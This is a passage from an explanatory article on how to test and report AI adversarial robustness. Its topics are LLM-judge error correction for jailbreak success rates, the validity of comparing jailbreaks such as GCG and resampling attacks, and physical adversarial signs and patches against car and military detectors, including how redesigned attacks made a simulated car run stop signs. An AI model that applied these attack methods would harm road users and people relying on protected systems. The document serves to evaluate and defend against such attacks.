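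where $n$ is the number of attempts that the judge marked, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of failures and successes that people labelled. With 10,000 attempts and 100 labels of each kind, the corrected rate is 2% plus or minus 5 points, which is useless. With 2,000 labelled failures, the margin falls to 1.2 points. More labelled successes would hardly help because $\theta^2$ is only 0.0004. Lee and colleagues therefore label a small pilot sample first and use it to decide how to divide the rest of the labels.

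When successes are this rare, it may take less work for people to check every output the judge flagged. In the example, they would read 670 outputs and find 180 real successes. The judge would have missed another 20, so they should also read a sample of the outputs it marked harmless.

The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates in the labelled sample and in the test, and attacks can change those rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit in which people labelled 6,642 outputs from four open models under five attack methods. A first judge had flagged all these outputs as harmful, but the people labelled only 1,437 of them harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges did little better on average than a coin toss. The audit probably makes judges look worse than they are on a whole test, because the first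 judge had already removed the obvious refusals.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of failed attempts as successes and its errors are independent, it will count 92% of inputs as broken within 50 attempts, even if no attack worked.

Applying the same correction to two models can make a comparison between them worse. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as $J=q-f$, which is the denominator of the correction, so a small $J$ magnifies every error. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. In such a case, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. These tests measured correct answers rather than successful attacks, but the arithmetic is the same. Testers should have people label outputs from each model and report the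 judge's error rates for each one separately.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Precise attack success rates can still be unsuitable for comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing these rates is meaningful if two conditions are met. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that the rates measure those quantities accurately. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

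Their main example is a published comparison of two jailbreaks on a Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, had a success rate of 0.89. GCG, which uses gradients to find a string of characters to add to the prompt, had a rate of 0.31. But for each harmful request, Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses and a scoring model chose the most promising, while GCG got one response. If each response has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%.

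Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often resampling alone succeeds. They sent 160 unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly varied. They counted a request as broken if any response succeeded, which gave a rate of 0.83. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, also with about 50 tries per request, the best reached 0.88 on this model and most were below 0.6. The two experiments used different judges, so the 0.05 gap is little evidence of a real difference. Still, a new jailbreak should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

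Despite this criticism, some comparisons between unequal numbers of attempts can still make sense. GCG took 500 optimisation steps per request, so an attacker might reasonably ask which method breaks more requests for the same money. To answer that, the tester would have to measure the cost of both attacks.

The choice of requests and judges can violate the second condition. The earlier study reported success rates above 0.80 for requests about political activities that supposedly broke OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests and found that answering would clearly break the policy for one, might for seven, and would not for two. In another study, a rule-based judge put one attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%, reversing which model appeared more vulnerable.

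A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make equal attack success rates look different. For example, attacks might succeed half the time on both systems, with the judge labelling 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The measured success rate would be 0.46 on the first system if the judge correctly flags 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, but 0.60 on the second if those figures are 90% and 30%.

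VentureBeat compared four developers' prompt-injection results from 2026, but readers can't rank the developers from these figures. Anthropic reported attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings, some of them after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks on its connectors, Meta used AgentDojo, and Google published no such test for Gemini 3.

### Whether the argument applies to robust accuracy

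Conceptual coherence matters just as much for classifiers. Robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 on one model is a different quantity from robust accuracy at 4/255 on another, and results for targeted and untargeted attacks also measure different things. Cinà and colleagues add that some studies report attack success at a fixed budget while others report the median size of the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so their results can't be compared directly. The area under the robust accuracy curve also depends on clean accuracy, so it is a poor way to compare models whose clean accuracy differs.

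Judging the output is a much smaller problem with a classifier, because software can compare its answer with the correct label. Wrong labels in the test set can cause errors, but the labels don't change with the attack.

The true robust accuracy of a fixed classifier depends only on the worst change within the budget, so extra steps and restarts bring the estimate closer to that figure without changing what it estimates. A tester can therefore fairly use a different adaptive attack on each defence, as long as each attack comes close to the worst case. If the threat model limits the attacker's queries, the number of attempts becomes part of what is being measured, as it is for language models.

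Measurement validity is the harder condition to meet. Suppose model A keeps 60% accuracy under attack and model B keeps 55%. Both figures are upper limits, so even with narrow confidence intervals, A's true robust accuracy could be 40% and B's 54%. Ranking A first requires evidence that the attacks came about equally close to the worst case on both models, such as equal computing budgets, attack code that reproduces known results, and a serious adaptive attack on each.

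### What a report must state

Official guidance covers only part of this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. According to ExecutiveGov, it recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and claims that don't go beyond what the benchmark measured. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on that draft and asks testers to keep full logs and record the exact settings and code. It leaves out red-team testing and the interpretation of results, so a report on an attack test needs more:

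- The system version. This includes the model, provider and date, the settings and system prompt, the version of the test code, and the safeguards that were on.
- The threat model. The report should give the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, the perturbation budget with its norm, and the claim that a successful attack would refute.
- The attacks and their settings. For each attack, a reader needs the library and version, the number of steps and restarts, whether it was adaptive, and how the same code performed on a model with a known result.
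- The attempts. The report should state how many the attacker got per input, what counted as a success, and how the tester combined the attempts. If a judge marked them, its error rates for each system belong here too.
- The baseline. Clean accuracy or utility without an attack must come from the same inputs and settings, along with any controls, such as the planning authority's plain grey sheeting.
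- The uncertainty. This means the number of independent inputs, an interval, the population it refers to, and a paired interval for any comparison.
- The failed attacks. A tester who tries 30 attack prompts on 50 tasks and reports only the best is partly reporting luck. The report should list all 30 and give the winner's success rate on new tasks.
- The untested attack families. A report on the authority's sheeting test, for example, should state that nobody tested poisoning or energy-latency attacks, and why.

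## What a measured drop says about real risk

Readers of a complete test report know how far accuracy fell and under which attack, but they may still not know whether to worry. Suppose a detector finds 95% of stop signs without an attack and 45% under one. Five things have to be true before this 50-point drop hurts anyone:

1. Somebody wants the detector to miss stop signs and has no easier way to cause the same trouble.
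2. That person can meet the conditions the tester assumed, such as knowing the model's parameters.
3. The attack works outside the test, on a printed sign that a moving camera sees in changing light.
4. The error gets past the rest of the system, including the software that tracks objects, the other sensors and the driver.
5. The car's mistake does harm. Running a stop sign at an empty junction usually doesn't.

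A test on stored pictures assumes the first three and ends before the last two. Researchers have studied the third and fourth most thoroughly for driving.

### Missed signs in a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether patterns that hide a stop sign from a detector also make a self-driving car run the sign. They printed full-size signs for five combinations of attack and detector, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and calculated how often the detector missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges. Then they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign at those rates. The car also had a tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, and software that plans its path, steers and brakes.

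The most effective attack made its detector miss the sign 71.2% of the time on average. But none of the five attacks made the car run the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, in ten trials at each speed.

The main reason was the tracker, which starts to follow a sign once it appears in several frames in a row (four in Baidu's Apollo driving software) and drops it only when it is missing from several in a row (six in Apollo). At 30 mph the simulated car needs about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one of the attacked detectors still found it in 90.4% of frames. If frames are independent, the chance that this detector misses the sign in six given frames is $0.096^6$, less than one in a million.

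The 71.2% is also much larger than the attack's effect on the detector. It is an average over all nine distance ranges, and the detector, an old one called YOLO v2, never found even the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. The same average for the unaltered sign is 66.4%, so the attack added 4.8 percentage points.

These failures did not show that cars are safe from altered signs, because Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the distances that matter to a moving car. They left out distances at which the car could no longer stop in time. They also gave more weight to signs that appear small in the image, because at a steady speed a car's camera captures many more frames of a sign when it is far away than when it is close. Earlier attacks had weighted all sizes equally.

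| Attack, detector and speed | Missed detections, original | Missed detections, redesigned | Runs past the sign, original | Runs past the sign, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2, 25 mph | 71.2% | 87.8% | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3, 25 mph | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3, 30 mph | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5, 35 mph | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% | 100% |

Missed detections rose by only 17 to 21 points, but in three of these four cases the car went from always stopping to never stopping. No fixed ratio relates missed detections to failures to stop, because the effect depends on where the misses occur.

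Whether an attack makes a car run a sign also depends on how hard the car brakes. With the original FTE attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph, a car braking at 6.0 m/s² never ran the sign under any of three tracker settings. A car braking at 3.4 m/s² ran it in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. The gentler braking takes about 36 metres instead of 20, so the car has to detect the sign from farther away, when it looks smaller. Softening the brakes for comfort could therefore make the car easier to attack, even if the model stays the same.

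In a similar test with pedestrians, an existing attack using a patterned T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of runs, and a redesigned shirt led to collisions in 82%. The published table doesn't include results for an ordinary T-shirt, so the pattern may not have caused all of these collisions. In all the experiments, the attacker had white-box access and the car relied on its camera.

### Hidden signs and commercial cars

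In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four recent car models past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park. The cars came from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they prepared the signs using public AI models as substitutes. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to show the driver the sign when it should have.

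Researchers tried 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, three times each. Two combinations worked every time and the rest never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against models the attacker couldn't see.

Despite the low average, one car had a serious weakness. Both successful signs were stop signs, and both fooled the same car model. An attacker who rented that model could try the same six stop signs and find two that worked. The published rates did not predict which ones would work. FTE, with a reported rate of 89.8%, failed on every car, while RP2, with 18.9%, produced one of the two successes. Three runs give only a rough estimate, though, with a 95% interval of 44% to 100% for three successes and 0% to 56% for none.

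One probable reason for the failures is that many cars remember signs. The researchers showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could register the sign. A fake sign has to succeed only once. If there are $m$ such moments and the attack succeeds at moment $j$ with probability $f_j$, the chances are

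$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j,\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

With five moments and a 50% chance at each, hiding works 3% of the time and faking 97%. When Wang and colleagues applied a similar calculation to test results from six public detectors, one hiding attack's success rate fell from 38.9% to 12.4%, while a fake sign from the same earlier paper reached 64.2%. They did not try fake signs on the cars, so the 6.67% covers only hiding attacks, which memory makes harder.

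Memory doesn't explain everything, however. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that failed had it.

The cars also drove at only 5 mph, for safety, which probably helped them recognise the signs. A sign visible from 50 metres stays in view for 22 seconds at that speed, but only 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. If a car needs one second to register a sign, and an attack hides the sign in 90% of the seconds it is in view, the formula gives a success rate of about 9% at 5 mph and 62% at 25 mph. An older paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports that signs made without access to one commercial car's model consistently fooled that car in real driving.

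### Attacks under military conditions

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues wrote *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in 2022. They imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable vehicle from AI systems that analyse aerial images, radar and intercepted speech.

Lack of knowledge was a small obstacle for attackers. An attacker with full knowledge of a simple CIFAR-10 classifier lowered its accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who had to guess the architecture and gather separate training data still lowered it to 18%, perhaps because the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so alike.

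Distance was a much bigger obstacle. The researchers attached printed patches, designed with full knowledge of the detectors, to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patches had cut detection to almost zero in digital tests, but on the real Jeep they stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at realistic military distances.

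They add that in video at 30 frames a second, an attack that worked on 99% of frames would still let the detector find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. But successive frames look nearly the same, so a patch that works on one will probably work on the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

Simple changes to speech recordings did more damage than a sophisticated attack. A program that recognises speakers was right 82% of the time on unaltered Mandarin recordings. Specially computed noise lowered this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a reduced sampling rate to 32%. The computed noise came from an attack on transcription software, so an attack designed for speaker recognition might have lowered accuracy more.

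Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding attacks pose less risk to military systems than academic papers imply, partly because simpler methods often work better. A tester should therefore include static, blur and other crude changes alongside the gradient attacks. The finding is a good reason not to fear gradient attacks in particular, but the speech system still lost 50 points to a change that listeners don't notice. The RAND study also left out decoys and attackers who break into the network, and the researchers warned that attacks on speech systems were improving quickly.

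A second sensor can defeat a patch designed for a camera, but only if the system combines its sensors well. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 even though it had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. Nobody was attacking the car, but its software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. This happened at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds, so the software failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Better tracking protected the simulated car from the effects of thousands of missed detections.

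### What attackers do now

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for attacks outside the laboratory. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" found two reports, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" found six.

They also studied phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, one security company's detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. The researchers reviewed about half of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion. The phishers had changed the style of the imitated company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped it on 20 and left out the name on 16. These tricks require no gradients or access to the detector, but they were enough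 to make its results uncertain.

Many real systems also make the usual research attacks awkward to carry out. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and unusual activity before a classifier judges the content of a post. A blocked spammer doesn't learn which check caught them. An attack like HopSkipJump, which can take thousands of queries, would probably fail at the first check.

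The number of queries is a poor guide to the time and effort an attack takes, however. In a 2021 competition to evade seven phishing detectors, the winning team of two used 320 queries and finished on the last of 42 days. The person who came third used 608 queries but finished on day 12. Most criminals would presumably prefer the faster method, even though it used more queries.

In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* cited earlier work by Apruzzese and repeated that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. But a lack of reports is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. The phishing study examined only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A fully successful attack would produce a confident classification of the page as harmless, and no analyst would see it.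 Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't rule out the use of gradients, since a change computed with them may look the same as a good guess. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that defenders are at a disadvantage in spotting attacks meant to leave something undetected.

Attackers may not need gradients. Nasr and colleagues point out that someone could attack Google's file classifier by random search, much as Square Attack does with images.

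The work that deterred attackers in 2022 may also be getting easier. Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that computing an adversarial example was the easy part and building a tool to produce many varied attacks without telltale marks was the hard part. AI agents can now do some of that engineering, as the *Claudini* experiments suggest. Past incidents are therefore a better guide to which attacks to test first than to which to leave out.

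### Errors in both directions

A test overstates risk when it gives the attacker more access than real attackers have, or measures the model under cleaner conditions than those it will be used in. It understates risk when its attacks are weak or it leaves out whole families of attacks. One test can contain both kinds of error, and they don't reliably cancel out. In the commercial-car study, the steady sunshine may have helped the attacks, and the low speed probably helped the cars.

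Tests also rarely combine different kinds of attack. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, if the attacker can get in. An intruder on the link between a camera and its detector could change every pixel by 8/255, which is impossible with a sticker. Zhang and colleagues exclude such intruders, partly because an intruder could do worse things. But an operator who would notice a dead camera might not notice slightly altered pictures.

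The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. A tester who assumes that an attacker has already broken into the system should therefore check how hard it would be to break in.

### SABER and testing in the field

Researchers can test at three levels, and each higher level covers more of the steps from a drop in accuracy to harm.

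| Level | What the tester runs | Typical measure | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The classifier or detector alone, on stored inputs | Robust accuracy | The physical world and the rest of the system |
| System | The model with its tracker, other sensors and controls | Stop signs run, collisions | Real users and most real conditions |
| Operational | The whole product, with its users, where they would use it | Journeys or missions completed | Attackers and conditions outside the exercise |

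Higher levels also give fewer results for the same effort. A computer can attack thousands of pictures overnight, whereas the commercial-car researchers needed more than two hours per car for up to 42 drives past a sign. It makes sense to use model tests to choose attacks for later stages, but not to keep only the top scorer. In the car study, the top scorer was FTE, which failed everywhere.

DARPA's SABER programme is an attempt at operational testing. DARPA says that nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings, and that the risks to AI systems on the battlefield remain largely unknown. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes a plan for a red team to combine physical, adversarial, cyber and electronic attacks, first on a self-driving ground vehicle and then on a drone. The attacks will count as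 successful if they lower the vehicle's average speed or make the drone fail more missions. Each system gets nine months, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9.

The programme scores the red team by

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

where $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to 1. Suppose attacks slow the vehicle from 20 mph to 8, so $P$ is 0.4. With $T=0.6$, $C=0.4$ and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, $R$ is 2.22. If the team then halves its preparation time, $R$ rises to 2.67, an improvement of 20%, although the vehicle is no slower than before. Counting time and cost is sensible because they affect who could carry out the attack, but a reader of the results should ask for $P$ separately.

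According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each experiment will last at least seven days, and the red team will have to deal with several sensors at once. The team's knowledge of the target will vary from white-box to "hidden-box", and its score will depend partly on the decisions of a person supervising the system. The programme will not cover language models.

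The programme was still awarding contracts in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract on 4 May. Kitware's work could continue into 2028, but outsiders may learn little from it because participants in the experiments need a secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

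### The same drop in a photo app and a border scanner

Most testers will never run a military exercise, but they can estimate each step and multiply. The expected harm from an attack in a year is roughly

$$H=A\,c\,\Delta\,s\,h$$

Here $A$ is the number of attempts, and $c$ is the share of attempts in which the attacker reproduces the test conditions. The measured drop, $\Delta$, is the number of extra errors per attacked input, $s$ is the share of those errors that the rest of the system fails to catch, and $h$ is the average harm per uncaught error.

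Suppose an app that sorts holiday photos and a border scanner that looks for smuggled goods both score 95% without an attack and 45% with one. The other figures in the table are invented.

| | Photo app | Border scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 200 |
| Attempts that reproduce the test conditions | 100% | 10% |
| Measured drop | 50 points | 50 points |
| Errors that get past other checks | 100% | 40% |
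| Harm per error | $0.01 | $500,000 |
| Expected harm a year | $5 | $2 million |

The photo app is easy to attack because anyone can alter a digital photograph, but the only harm is a photo in the wrong album. Few smugglers could make packaging that fools the scanner, and officers catch most of what it misses, but the expected harm from attacks on the scanner is still 400,000 times as great.

The 10% is probably the least certain figure for the scanner. The expected harm is $200,000 if only 1% of smugglers can reproduce the attack, but $16 million if a gang starts selling packaging that works and 80% of smugglers use it. If the share stays at 10%, a better attack that increased the drop from 50 points to 60 would raise the harm only from $2 million to $2.4 million. The border agency might therefore learn more from one trial with printed packaging than from another month of attacks on stored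 images.

An average is also the wrong way to judge risk when a single successful attack would be a disaster. An agency that scans for explosives should limit the chance that even one gets through.

### Setting a threshold and deciding when to retest

The same formula gives the largest acceptable drop:

$$\Delta_{\max}=\frac{H_{\max}}{A\,c\,s\,h}$$

If the border agency can tolerate $400,000 of expected harm a year, the largest acceptable drop is 400,000/4,000,000, or 10 points, so the scanner needs a robust accuracy of at least 85%. On 400 test images, it would have to get at least 354 right for the lower end of the 95% interval to reach 85%. If the photo company can tolerate $1,000 a year, any drop would be acceptable.

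The agency could also meet its limit without improving the model. If a second check stopped 92% of the scanner's extra errors instead of 60%, the expected harm would fall to $400,000 even with a 50-point drop. Strengthening that check may well be cheaper than adversarial training, and it would also catch some errors that attacks didn't cause.

The agency should choose the threshold before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the scanner achieved. It also needs some margin for better attacks. If the last improvement to the attack lowered the scanner's result by another three points, passing by one point is not very reassuring. The planning authority can check its own 80% in the same way. If ten landowners a year lay printed sheeting over their land, the classifier will miss about two building sites, which inspectors may find after the next survey flight. That seems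 tolerable, though missing the same share of explosives would not be.

A pass is valid only while the assumptions behind it are true. The tester should repeat the test when any of these things happen:

- The developer changes the model, its training data or a defence. When Zhang and colleagues digitally added simulated radar reflectors to the vehicles in radar images, a detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32%. Retraining on such images brought it back to 56% against the same trick.
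- Engineers change the rest of the system. New brake settings, a different tracker or fewer human checks can all change the result while the model stays the same.
- Attackers gain access. The developer may publish the parameters, for instance, or open a demonstration page.
- Researchers publish a stronger attack, or somebody releases software that makes an old one easy to use.
- The owner starts to use the system for something more important. A land-use classifier that was good enough for choosing where to send inspectors may not be good enough for issuing fines.
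- Operators see an unexplained run of errors, especially if they all benefit the same people.

The owner should also set a date for the next test, even if none of these things happens, because attacks can become easier to carry out without the owner noticing.
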